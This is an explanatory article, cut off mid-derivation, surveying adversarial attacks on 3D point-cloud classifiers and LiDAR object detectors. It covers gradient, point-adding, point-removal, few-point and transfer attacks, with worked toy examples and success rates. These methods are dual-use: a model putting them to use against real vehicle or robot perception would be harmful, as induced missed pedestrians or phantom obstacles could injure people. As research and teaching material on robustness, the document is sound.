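# Adversarial attacks on 3D point clouds and robotic vision, and whether sparse, high-dimensional data makes them easier

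## What is a point cloud, and what does it mean to attack one?

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surfaces around a sensor. Self-driving cars, drones and indoor robots collect point clouds and usually use a neural network to identify and locate what is near them. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can make such a network give a wrong answer, even where a person would notice little or nothing. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers found the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in 2013, and *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) extended them to networks that work directly on 3D points.

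In a car, the wrong answer could be a misclassified cyclist, a missed van, or an obstacle that isn't there. A common explanation for this weakness is that two properties of point clouds enlarge the attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can influence a system's input. Point clouds are sparse, because most of the space they span is empty, and high-dimensional, because every point adds three numbers that an attacker could change. Whether these properties do enlarge the attack surface depends on how the term is defined and how the points are produced.

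### Where the points come from

LiDAR, the main source of point clouds on self-driving cars, measures distance with laser light. The sensor sends out a short pulse and times the reflection. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PRI-Net*, give the standard formula for the range $r$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ the travel time:

$$r = \frac{c \cdot \Delta t}{2}$$

The division by two is there because the light goes out and comes back. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. The scanning mechanism supplies the direction of the beam, a horizontal angle $\theta$ and a vertical angle $\phi$, and together with the range these fix one point:

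$$(x, y, z) = (r\cos\phi\cos\theta,\; r\cos\phi\sin\theta,\; r\sin\phi)$$

Most units also store the strength of the reflection as a fourth number, the intensity.

A typical car LiDAR spins a column of lasers and repeats this measurement at each small step of the rotation. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a widely used model, yields about 120,000 points per rotation and 1.2 million per second, according to *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022). The number of points per rotation varies because, as *Lisco* (2017) points out, some pulses hit nothing, such as those aimed at the sky, and return no point. The beams fan out at fixed angles, so the density of points falls with the square of the range. A car 40 metres away collects roughly a quarter of the points it would at 20 metres.

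Depth cameras, common on indoor robots, take a picture in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Software then reverses the camera's projection, so that a pixel at column $u$ and row $v$ with depth $z$ becomes the point with $x = (u - c_x)z/f_x$ and $y = (v - c_y)z/f_y$, where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. Radar, which uses radio waves, returns far fewer points than LiDAR, but it has a long range and also measures an object's speed. *Radar Enlighten the Dark* (2023) reports that the cars that recorded the nuScenes data set carried five radar units with a range of up to 250 metres.

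Point clouds are an awkward input for methods built around images. An image records colours at fixed positions in a grid, so each pixel always has the same neighbours, whereas in a point cloud the positions are the data. The number of points varies, and they lie only on surfaces that face the sensor, with empty space between those surfaces. The points also have no inherent order. A computer has to store them as a list, but all $n!$ possible orderings of $n$ points describe the same shape.

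### How PointNet classifies a set of points

The network that most of the attack literature takes as its first target is PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed around the problem of order. The problem is real. When they fed the points of a shape as a plain list to an ordinary network, it named only 24.2% of test shapes correctly. Their solution works in three steps:

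1. One small network, the same for every point, turns the three coordinates of each point into a list of features (1,024 of them in the standard version). No point influences another at this stage.
2. For each feature, the model keeps the largest value that any point produced and throws the rest away. This is max pooling. A maximum doesn't depend on the order of the values or on how many there are, so shuffling the list changes nothing.
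3. A final classifier turns the 1,024 maxima into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

The model computes $f(\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}) = \gamma(\max_i h(x_i))$, where $h$ is the shared network and $\gamma$ is the final classifier. This basic version reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% using an average instead of the maximum. Adding two networks that rotate and stretch the input and the features into a standard alignment raised accuracy to 89.2%.

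A toy version with four points and two features shows the mechanics. Suppose feature 1 is a point's height, feature 2 is its distance from the vertical axis, and the final classifier answers "bottle" if the first maximum exceeds the second and "bowl" otherwise. (PointNet learns its features from data, and they are rarely this easy to describe.)

| Point | Coordinates (x, y, z) | Feature 1: height | Feature 2: distance from axis |
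|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| B | (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | (0.1, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | | **0.9** | **0.5** |

The summary of the whole shape is (0.9, 0.5), and the answer is "bottle". Removing points C and D would not change the summary, because only A and B determine it. A and B are the critical points of this cloud.

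### From points to boxes

PointNet takes about a thousand points from a single object. A LiDAR scan of a street has around a hundred times as many and contains dozens of objects, so a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) does this by dividing the space in front of the car into voxels, boxes 20 centimetres wide and long and 40 centimetres high. In each occupied voxel, a small network similar to PointNet computes features for the points and takes the maximum of each feature. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, then combine information from neighbouring voxels. The output is a set of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score and seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the direction the object faces.

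*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) replaced the voxels with pillars, vertical columns 16 centimetres on a side that run the full height of the scene. Each pillar's features become one pixel of a map seen from above, and a fast image network then processes the map. PointPillars processed 62 scans per second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet.

Both designs give a measure of how empty a scan is. VoxelNet's grid for cars has 10 × 400 × 352 cells, about 1.4 million, so even if each of 100,000 points fell in a different voxel, 93% of the voxels would be empty. PointPillars' grid has 220,000 pillars, and a typical scan fills 6,000 to 9,000 of them, leaving about 97% empty.

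Detectors have grown much larger since PointNet, which had 3.5 million parameters. *STELLAR* (2026) describes driving models with up to 500 million parameters, trained on more than 50 million examples. Much of the evidence on attacks comes from the older, smaller networks, so results from 2019 or 2020 may not apply to 3D perception in general.

### What the attacker may change

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The model is already trained, and the attacker touches only what goes into it. (Tampering with the training data is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.)

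With a point cloud there are three ways to modify the input, and *APC* (2026), a recent paper on defences, still sorts the field by them. The attacker can shift points, add points or remove points. Each one is enough to turn the toy bottle into a bowl:

- Shift: lower A from 0.9 to 0.49. The maxima become (0.49, 0.5).
- Add: put a fifth point at height 0.1, 0.91 away from the axis. The maxima become (0.9, 0.91).
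- Remove: delete A. The greatest remaining height is C's, and the maxima become (0.4, 0.5).

Only the first has a close counterpart in images, where an attacker changes pixel values but can't insert a new pixel. Not every study allows all three. Xiang and colleagues, for example, ruled out removal so that the points would still cover the whole object.

Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace all of a bottle's points to turn it into a bowl, so every study sets a perturbation budget, which caps how much the attacker can change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) describes three common ways to measure the change when points are shifted. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest shift of any point, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of points that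 changed.

Which of two attacks is smaller can depend on how the change is measured. In the toy example, lowering A by 0.41 changes one point, and both the largest shift and the total distance are 0.41. The attacker could instead lower A by 0.21 and push B outwards by 0.21, which gives maxima of (0.69, 0.71) and again the label "bowl". The largest shift is then only 0.21 and the total distance about 0.30, but two points have changed. A claim that a model "needs only a tiny change" therefore means little unless we know which quantity the researchers limited.

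These norms compare points pair by pair, so they can't be used when the number of points changes. For added points, Xiang and colleagues take each point of the altered cloud, find the nearest original point, and square the distance between the two. The largest of these values is their Hausdorff distance, and the average is their Chamfer measure. Both are zero when points are only removed, because every remaining point coincides with an original one. Naderi and Bajić define the Chamfer distance in both directions, from the altered cloud to the original and back, and add the values instead of averaging them. Because definitions differ, Chamfer values from different papers often can't be compared.

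The same budget can also correspond to different physical distances, because experiments on single objects usually rescale each shape so that its coordinates run from −1 to 1. A budget of 0.05 on that scale is 10 centimetres on a car four metres long and a few millimetres on a bottle.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants and knows. In a targeted attack, the model must output a specific wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, so Xiang and colleagues tested only targeted ones. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how the output changes when each point moves slightly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, or build an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most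 practical, and white-box attacks the right way to test a system against the worst case. If the system has a defence, the worst case is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence.

### Data sets and scores

Most attack papers use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 classes such as chairs, cars and bottles. Researchers sample points, usually 1,024, evenly from the surface of each model. Because no sensor is involved, no side is hidden from view, there is no background, and the points don't thin out with distance. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, a less tidy dataset of 2,902 objects in 15 categories, cut from scans of real rooms, often with parts missing and clutter attached.

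KITTI is the oldest of the usual driving benchmarks, with 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans and labelled cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released *nuScenes*, which has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with one LiDAR, five radars and six cameras. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of the same length. The dataset's harder test level counts every object that received at least one LiDAR point, so a detector may have to find a pedestrian from a single point.

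Two scores describe attacks on classifiers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal, and adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two don't always add up to 100%, because a targeted attack that aims for "bowl" but makes the model misclassify the object as "vase" counts as a failed attempt and still lowers adversarial accuracy.

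Detectors need a different score because they can miss objects as well as invent them. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, it combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found, across all confidence thresholds, and then averages the results over the classes. Benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct box. According to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), nuScenes uses the distance between the centres of the predicted and real boxes, with thresholds from 0.5 to 4 metres, while Waymo requires a 3D overlap of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. On KITTI's bird's-eye-view test, for example, PointPillars scored 66.2 and VoxelNet 58.3. Missed and phantom objects both lower mAP, so a drop doesn't by itself show which one an attack caused.

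### Attacks and corruptions

Rain, dirt, occlusion and electronic noise also remove or displace points. This damage is called corruption when nobody chose it to fool the model. A model that withstands heavy corruption can still be easily fooled by an attack.

PointNet is the clearest case. Qi and colleagues deleted half of the points from each ModelNet40 shape and lost only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on how they picked the points. When they replaced 20% of the points with random outliers, accuracy stayed above 80% if the network had been trained with outliers. They took this as evidence that the design is robust. In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), Sun, Koenig and colleagues later attacked a PointNet that classified 88.3% of clean shapes correctly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method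 that moves the points in many small steps, and allowed no coordinate to change by more than 0.05. Accuracy fell to 1.3%. With a limit of 0.01, it fell to 7.1%. Qi and colleagues had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the training shapes, so points typically moved farther in their training than the 0.01 attack allows.

Random damage can also reduce accuracy sharply. When Qi and colleagues removed half of the points at random, the accuracy of VoxNet, an older network that works on voxels, dropped from 86.3% to 46.0%. Poor accuracy on corrupted data therefore doesn't prove that there was an attack, and withstanding random damage isn't evidence that a network is safe from attackers.

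### Attack surface and the smallest successful change

NIST's glossary of computer security terms defines a system's *attack surface* as the places on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For a car with LiDAR, these would include the street, where somebody can leave an object; the sensor's receiver, which accepts light from any source; and the computers that carry the points to the model.

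The size of the smallest successful change describes how close a model's decision boundary is to a given input. For an input $x$, a model $F$, a set of permitted edits and a measure $D$ of the size of a change, it is the smallest $D(x, x')$ for which a permitted edit turns $x$ into an $x'$ that $F$ gets wrong. It doesn't measure whether anyone could make that change.

A model can be easy to fool but hard for attackers to reach, or the reverse. A classifier on a locked-down computer may fail when its points move by just 0.01, although no outsider can move them. Adding a second sensor to a car gives attackers another way in, but it may also make the car's model harder to fool, because the attacker now has to make two kinds of data agree. The claim that sparse data "enlarges the attack surface" could therefore mean that attackers have more places to interfere or that less interference is enough,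 and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Even the freedom to put points anywhere, which is a matter of access, doesn't clearly favour the attacker. Xiang and colleagues listed the huge number of possible positions as one difficulty of their attack, because searching all of them directly was infeasible. Naderi and Bajić argue that images are typically easier to attack because they have fewer dimensions to perturb. This reverses the usual claim that more dimensions make attacks easier, and its premise is also doubtful, since a ModelNet40 shape of 1,024 points consists of 3,072 numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528.

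## How is a small change that fools a 3D classifier found?

A white-box attacker can use the gradient of the model's loss to find a change without searching through all possible positions. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives the direction to move each coordinate to raise the loss, and how much effect each move has. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 values for a shape of 1,024 points, so the large number of coordinates adds very little work for the attacker.

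### Following the gradient

The simplest attack moves every coordinate by the same small amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss $L$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, adapted this gradient-sign step from attacks on images:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

PGD repeats the step many times and brings the result back inside the perturbation budget after each one. If no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$, and $\Delta_t$ is the total shift after $t$ steps, the rule is

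$$\Delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\Delta_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \Delta_t))\big)$$

where the clip function cuts any value beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to the limit.

The toy classifier from the previous section is small enough to attack by hand. It outputs "bottle" if the greatest height of any point exceeds the greatest distance from the vertical axis, and "bowl" otherwise. Let $L$ be the greatest distance minus the greatest height, so the output changes from "bottle" to "bowl" when $L$ reaches zero. Point A, at (0, 0, 0.9), is the highest, and point B, at (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), is the farthest from the axis, at a distance of 0.5, so the attack starts at $L = -0.4$.

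Lowering A raises $L$, so A's gradient is (0, 0, −1). B's gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points straight away from the axis. C and D have a gradient of zero, because neither sets a maximum. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.18$, the first step moves A to (0, 0, 0.8) and B to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the second step goes in the same directions:

| | Height of A | Distance of B | $L$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
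| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | bottle |
| After step 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.16 | bottle |
| After step 2, before clipping | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 | bowl |
| After step 2, clipped to 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 | bowl |

With a budget of 0.15, the attack would fail, because clipping would hold A at 0.75 and B at 0.71, and further steps could not raise $L$ above −0.04. A cap on each coordinate also allows a point to move farther than the cap itself. B moved 0.18 along each of two axes, so it travelled 0.25 in total.

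The sign step is crude because it moves B diagonally, although the gradient points in a slightly different direction. Zhang and colleagues got a stronger attack and steadier progress by dividing the whole gradient by its length and stepping along the result.

### Trading success against distance

PGD fixes the budget in advance and then looks for the most harmful change inside it. Xiang and colleagues went the other way and looked for the smallest change that works. They minimise a sum of two terms:

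$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') + \lambda \, D(x, x')$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the original and the altered shape, and $f$ measures how far the attack still is from its goal. With $Z_i$ for the model's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ for the class the attacker wants,

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

This is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, and it falls to zero when the target catches up.

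Whether the attack succeeds depends on the weight $\lambda$. In the toy example, suppose the attacker lowers A and pushes B outwards by the same amount $s$. Then $f$ is $0.4 - 2s$, and the $\ell_2$ distance is $1.41s$. If $\lambda$ is above 1.41, any movement raises the weighted distance more than it lowers $f$, so the points stay where they are. Below 1.41, the points move until $s = 0.2$, where the label flips. The right value differs from shape to shape, so Xiang and colleagues search for it in ten rounds, halving the range each time, and keep the smallest successful change.

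In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) call this a soft constraint and PGD's fixed budget a hard one. Xiang and colleagues took 25 ModelNet40 objects from each of ten classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify every object as each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attempts succeeded. The average $\ell_2$ distance was 0.30, and for the hardest pair of classes it was 0.47. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, 0.30 moves each point by just under 0.01, or about 2 centimetres on a car four metres long. Because the distance had no cap, 0.30 is the average the attacks ended up using, and the 100% success rate would have been lower under a tight limit.

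For added points, Xiang and colleagues replace the $\ell_2$ distance with the two shape distances that the previous section described in words. For an original cloud $S$ and an altered cloud $S'$, they are

$$D_{\text{Hausdorff}} = \max_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \|x - y\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{Chamfer}} = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \|x - y\|^2$$

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) defines the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances differently. Its formulas leave the distances between points unsquared, measure in both directions and keep the larger result. Suppose an attacker turns the toy bottle into a bowl by adding one point 0.41 beyond B. The first pair of formulas gives a Hausdorff distance of 0.17 and a Chamfer distance of 0.03, while the second pair gives 0.41 and 0.08.

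### Adding points

An attacker who wants to add points can't compute a gradient for a point that isn't in the cloud yet. Xiang and colleagues therefore place each new point exactly on top of an existing one, preferably a critical point. Because the classifier uses max pooling, these duplicates don't change its output at first. The optimisation then moves them away from the surface, and the attacker discards those that hardly moved.

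This attack also succeeded in every attempt. With the Hausdorff distance, which depends only on the farthest point, it added an average of 88 points and kept them all fairly close to the original ones. It needed only 51 with the Chamfer distance, which is an average, but some of those stood out clearly.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that scattered points in mid-air are hard to produce in the real world, so they also tried adding one to three compact clusters of 32 points. To find places for them, they collected the critical points of eight objects from the target class and looked for spots where many lay close together. One cluster succeeded in 78.8% of attempts, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. A single cluster had to be 0.54 across on average, beside an object that fits in a ball of radius 1, while three clusters needed to be only 0.18 across each. They also tried using miniature aeroplanes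 as the clusters, to imitate small drones hovering near the object. One aeroplane worked in 54.6% of attempts and three in 97.3%.

### Removing points

Point removal is harder to optimise because a point is either in the list or not, with no state in between at which to measure a slope. Testing every possible set of points is also impractical, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of points.

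Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, replace the deletion with sliding the point towards the centre of the cloud. This has nearly the same effect because the outer points carry the shape, while a point at the centre gives the network almost no information about the object. To test this, they either deleted 100 of a shape's 1,024 points or moved them to the centre. PointNet classified the two versions the same way in more than 95% of cases.

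A movement has a gradient. If $r_i$ is the distance of point $i$ from the centre (the median of each coordinate), the point's saliency is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} \, r_i^2$$

A high saliency means that pulling the point inwards would raise the loss, so the network relies on that point. In the toy example, A has a saliency of 0.31, B has −0.18, and C and D have zero. The attacker therefore deletes A, and the network classifies the bottle as a bowl. Deleting B would increase the network's confidence in "bottle".

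Zheng and colleagues delete five points at a time and then recompute all the scores, because the remaining points matter more once others are gone. After 200 deletions, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 44.3%. Deleting the same number at random left it at 87.7%, and deleting the critical points that set the most features left it at 58.1%. Two networks that also use each point's surroundings stayed more accurate. PointNet++, which applies PointNet to small neighbourhoods and then to groups of them, remained at 58.5%, and DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and compares them, remained at 64.2%. Deleting points with negative saliency instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%.

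For networks with max pooling, Zhang and colleagues found a more direct way to estimate how much removing a critical point affects the class score. In each feature where that point supplied the largest value, the second-largest value replaces it, so the change in the feature is known exactly. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the class score gives the estimate.

Not all of the lost accuracy shows a weakness in the network, though. The deleted points tend to form clumps, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects. An object that has lost its most distinctive part isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense.

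### Changing only a few points

Most attacks that shift points move nearly all of them, if only slightly. Kim and colleagues instead looked for the smallest number of points that is enough. They give every point a switch $a_i$ that is 1 if the attack may move it and 0 if not, and minimise

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i a_i + \lambda_2 \, D(P, P') + h(P')$$

where $h$ is zero once the model is wrong. On-off switches have no gradient either, so the optimisation lets each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1 and counts every switch above zero as on.

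Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the attack moved 36 of 1,024 points on average, about 4%, and succeeded in 89.4% of cases. Adding 38 new points worked about as well, succeeding in 89.0% of cases. The attack minimised both the number of points and the distance, without a fixed budget, and any wrong label counted as a success. About half of the chosen points were critical points, and 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of one. DGCNN again resisted better. The attack moved 107 of its points and succeeded in only 62.2% of cases.

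*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, December 2025) presents SCP, the attack with the best few-point result so far. Earlier methods chose points one by one, as if each contributed separately, whereas SCP looks for points that work well together. It starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and builds up a subset on which the attacker's loss (the quantity to be minimised) is locally convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. For a convex function, a weighted mix of several moves gives a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses from making each move alone. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) This property is weaker than the paper's claim that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, but it is enough to guide the selection.

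SCP succeeded in 100% of cases on all four networks tested. On ModelNet40 it moved these numbers of points, out of 1,024:

| Network | Type | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | max pooling over single points | 34 |
| DGCNN | links between neighbouring points | 62 |
| PTv1 | transformer | 52 |
| Mamba3D | state-space model | 49 |

The numbers were almost the same on ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects. Tang and colleagues say this is two orders of magnitude fewer points than in attacks that move the whole cloud, but by their own figures it is about a twentieth as many.

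When an attack moves fewer points, each one has to move farther. With a limit of two points, SCP fooled PointNet in 87.8% of cases, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.449. That is roughly 0.3 per point, or 60 centimetres for a four-metre car at the usual scale. With 34 points, it is about 0.09 per point. SCP set no cap on the $\ell_2$ distance, and its distance isn't always the smallest among attacks. On DGCNN it was 1.38, slightly more than the 1.35 of SI-Adv, an older attack that moved all 1,024 points.

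### Why the success rates can't be ranked

All of these attacks hit the same network on the same data set, yet the numbers don't form a league table:

| Attack | Goal | Limit on the change | Result on PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, shifting | one chosen wrong class | no cap, average $\ell_2$ distance 0.30 | 100% success |
| Zheng and colleagues, removal | any wrong class | 200 points | 44.3% accuracy left |
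| Kim and colleagues, shifting | any wrong class | no cap, average 36 points | 89.4% success |
| Hamdi and colleagues, shifting | any wrong class | 0.18 per coordinate | 98.8% success |
| Tang and colleagues, shifting (SCP) | any wrong class | no cap, average 34 points | 100% success |

The second attack can delete a fifth of the object but can't move any points. On a four-metre car, the fourth can move every point by up to 36 centimetres along each of the three axes, or a total distance of about 62 centimetres. These two attacks can't be ranked by strength. Even the same attack can get very different scores in different tests. When Kim and colleagues reran the attack by Xiang and colleagues with 250 steps and the easier goal of producing any wrong class, it succeeded in only 85.9% of cases instead of 100%. Comparisons are fair only if one team runs all the attacks under the same limit and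 with similar effort.

The older numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Tang and colleagues tuned five attacks that move the whole cloud to maximize their success, and each reached 100% on all four networks, including the two newest. *Topo-ADV* (2026), an attack guided by the topology of the shape (roughly, its connected pieces and holes), also reached 100% on PointNet and DGCNN, taking about eight seconds per cloud. A white-box attacker with no tight limit on the size of the change can fool these classifiers practically every time. Researchers therefore now try to move fewer points, make the result look more natural and fool other models as well.

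### Staying inconspicuous

The first attacks often left points floating next to the object. The defence paper *PWAVEP* (2026) attributes this to researchers reusing image methods with little change. A distance term alone doesn't prevent it, because a single point far from the surface barely changes the average distance.

One remedy adds a curvature term to the objective. The term compares how sharply the surface bends around each point before and after the attack, so it penalizes a point that leaves the surface even if the point hasn't moved far. Other attacks control which way points move. A point that slides along the surface looks as if the sensor had sampled a slightly different spot, and the shape stays the same. *PWAVEP* lists two attacks that use this idea in some form, and a third, HiT-ADV, that hides its changes where the surface already bends sharply.

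Low-frequency attacks shift neighbouring points in similar ways. They treat the shifts as a signal spread over the surface and suppress the parts that change quickly from one point to the next. This leaves a gentle bulge or dent instead of a rough surface.

Attacks can also deform the whole shape. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) uses a cage, a coarse frame around the object whose corners pull nearby points along when they move. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) changes the medial axis, a kind of skeleton inside the shape, and rebuilds the surface around it. Both attacks are designed to make changes that a filter for stray points won't remove.

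Papers on these attacks usually call a change "inconspicuous" when it scores low on a formula. *Topo-ADV*, for example, reports how much the spread of curvature values has changed. Such a score can rule out stray points and rough patches, but it doesn't test whether a person would notice the change.

### Fooling a network the attacker can't see

A black-box attacker can't access the target's gradients, but an attack built on another network may also fool the target, which is called transfer. Early attacks that shifted points rarely transferred. When Xiang and colleagues tested their shifted clouds on other networks, counting any wrong answer as a success, the clouds fooled PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases, DGCNN in 1.9%, and a second PointNet, trained from a different random starting point, in 5.5%. Adding three clusters of points worked better, fooling the second PointNet in 48.3% of cases and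 DGCNN in 16.9%.

Such an attack exploits quirks of one trained network that others don't share. Zhang and colleagues improved transfer by adding momentum, so that each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. Hamdi and colleagues, in AdvPC, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from it. Because they trained the autoencoder on ordinary shapes, it tends to rebuild ordinary shapes, and the odd details of an attack get lost. AdvPC therefore has to fool the classifier $F$ twice, once with the altered cloud $x'$ and once with the autoencoder's reconstruction $G(x')$:

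$$\min_{x'} \; (1 - \gamma) \, f(F(x')) + \gamma \, f(F(G(x'))) \quad \text{with every coordinate shift at most } \epsilon$$

A change that remains after the autoencoder reconstructs the point cloud is more likely to be a real change of shape, which will also affect other networks. In one example, a toilet altered by AdvPC looked like a chair after reconstruction.

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a budget of 0.18, attacks built on PointNet fooled DGCNN in 22.4% of cases, compared with 6.8% for the method of Xiang and colleagues under the same limit. Over all pairs of networks and budgets from 0 to 0.75, the averages were 24.9% and 11.5%. This improvement came with lower success on the attacked network itself, which fell from 100% to 94.8% for DGCNN.

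Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, observed that different networks rely on much the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Their attack, CFG, uses gradients to find the features in a middle layer of the attacker's own network that matter most for the correct answer, and concentrates on destroying them. Adding CFG to a plain attack on PointNet raised its success rate against one version of PointNet++ from 14.9% to 81.6%. CFG averaged 53.1% across pairs of four older networks at a budget of 0.18, compared with 30.8% for AdvPC.

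Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, went further with an attack called CoSA. It encodes the cloud as 384 numbers and describes these as a mixture of five typical shapes of the same class. The attack may then change the typical shapes, but only along three shared directions, before a decoder turns the numbers back into points. The following success rates are for attacks built on PointNet with a budget of 0.18 on ModelNet40:

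| Attack | DGCNN | PCT (transformer) | PointMamba (state-space model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| AdvPC | 22.4% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CFG | 39.3% | 30.4% | 50.8% |
| CoSA | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

Every row has the same limit, so the attacks can be compared, although CoSA ran for 2,000 steps and the original versions of AdvPC and CFG ran for 200. The limit is also large, at more than three times the 0.05 that was enough for the PGD attack on PointNet in the previous section. Tang and colleagues measured several attacks that transfer well and found that they also tend to distort the shape more.

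On ScanObjectNN, CoSA's rates were higher still, between 63.6% and 73.6%. Pang and colleagues saw the same rise with every attack they tried and attributed it to the target networks, which do poorly on real scans even without an attack. A success rate that counts every wrong answer includes mistakes the network would have made anyway.

CoSA's gain came mostly from restricting the attack. When Tang and colleagues let it change the 384 numbers freely, it fooled DGCNN in 27.4% of cases, half the rate with the restrictions. Allowing more than three directions brought little or no benefit. A larger search space didn't help the attacker, at least for transfer.

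## Which other robot perception tasks can be attacked?

Besides the classification of single objects, researchers have attacked the tasks a self-driving car uses point clouds for, such as finding every object in a street, telling road from pavement and working out its own position. They have also attacked the way a robot arm decides where to grip. There are many studies of attacks on LiDAR detection but few on grasping, and most studies show only that the output is wrong, without measuring what the robot then does.

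*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) describes how such an error spreads through a self-driving car. Perception models turn the sensor data into a description of the surroundings, a decision module picks an action such as changing lanes, a path planner works out the route, and a control system steers and brakes. Decision-making and planning typically use the description rather than the points, so a planner may have no way to detect errors in it.

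Most of the attacks in this section change recorded or simulated data on a computer, so they don't show whether anyone could make the same changes through a real sensor.

### Three ways for a detector to fail

A LiDAR detector can miss a real object, report one that isn't there, or draw a box in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. An attack can cause several of these failures at once. In *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (2025), small shifts to the scans of two connected cars caused false boxes, displaced boxes and missed objects.

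If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner may not brake. If it reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car may brake hard unnecessarily, which Kim and Kaur point out could injure the passengers. A misplaced bounding box gives the planner the wrong gap to the car ahead.

According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, a proposed box counts as a detection if its overlap with the real box exceeds one threshold and its confidence exceeds another. An attacker can therefore "hide" an object by lowering either number enough. The Waymo benchmark requires an overlap of 0.7 for vehicles. A box of the right size falls below that if it is shifted 71 centimetres along a four-metre car, or 32 centimetres sideways if the car is 1.8 metres wide. The benchmark then counts the car as missed, although the planner would still have a car to avoid in roughly the right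 place. Conversely, a box that faces backwards overlaps perfectly and does not lower mAP, but software that predicts traffic would predict that the car will drive the other way.

### Why voxels get in the way of gradients

PGD needs to know how the output changes when a point moves slightly. Detectors such as PointPillars make this harder because they first sort the points into cells. For a cell of width $w$, the cell number of a point at position $x$ is

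$$i = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{w} \right\rfloor$$

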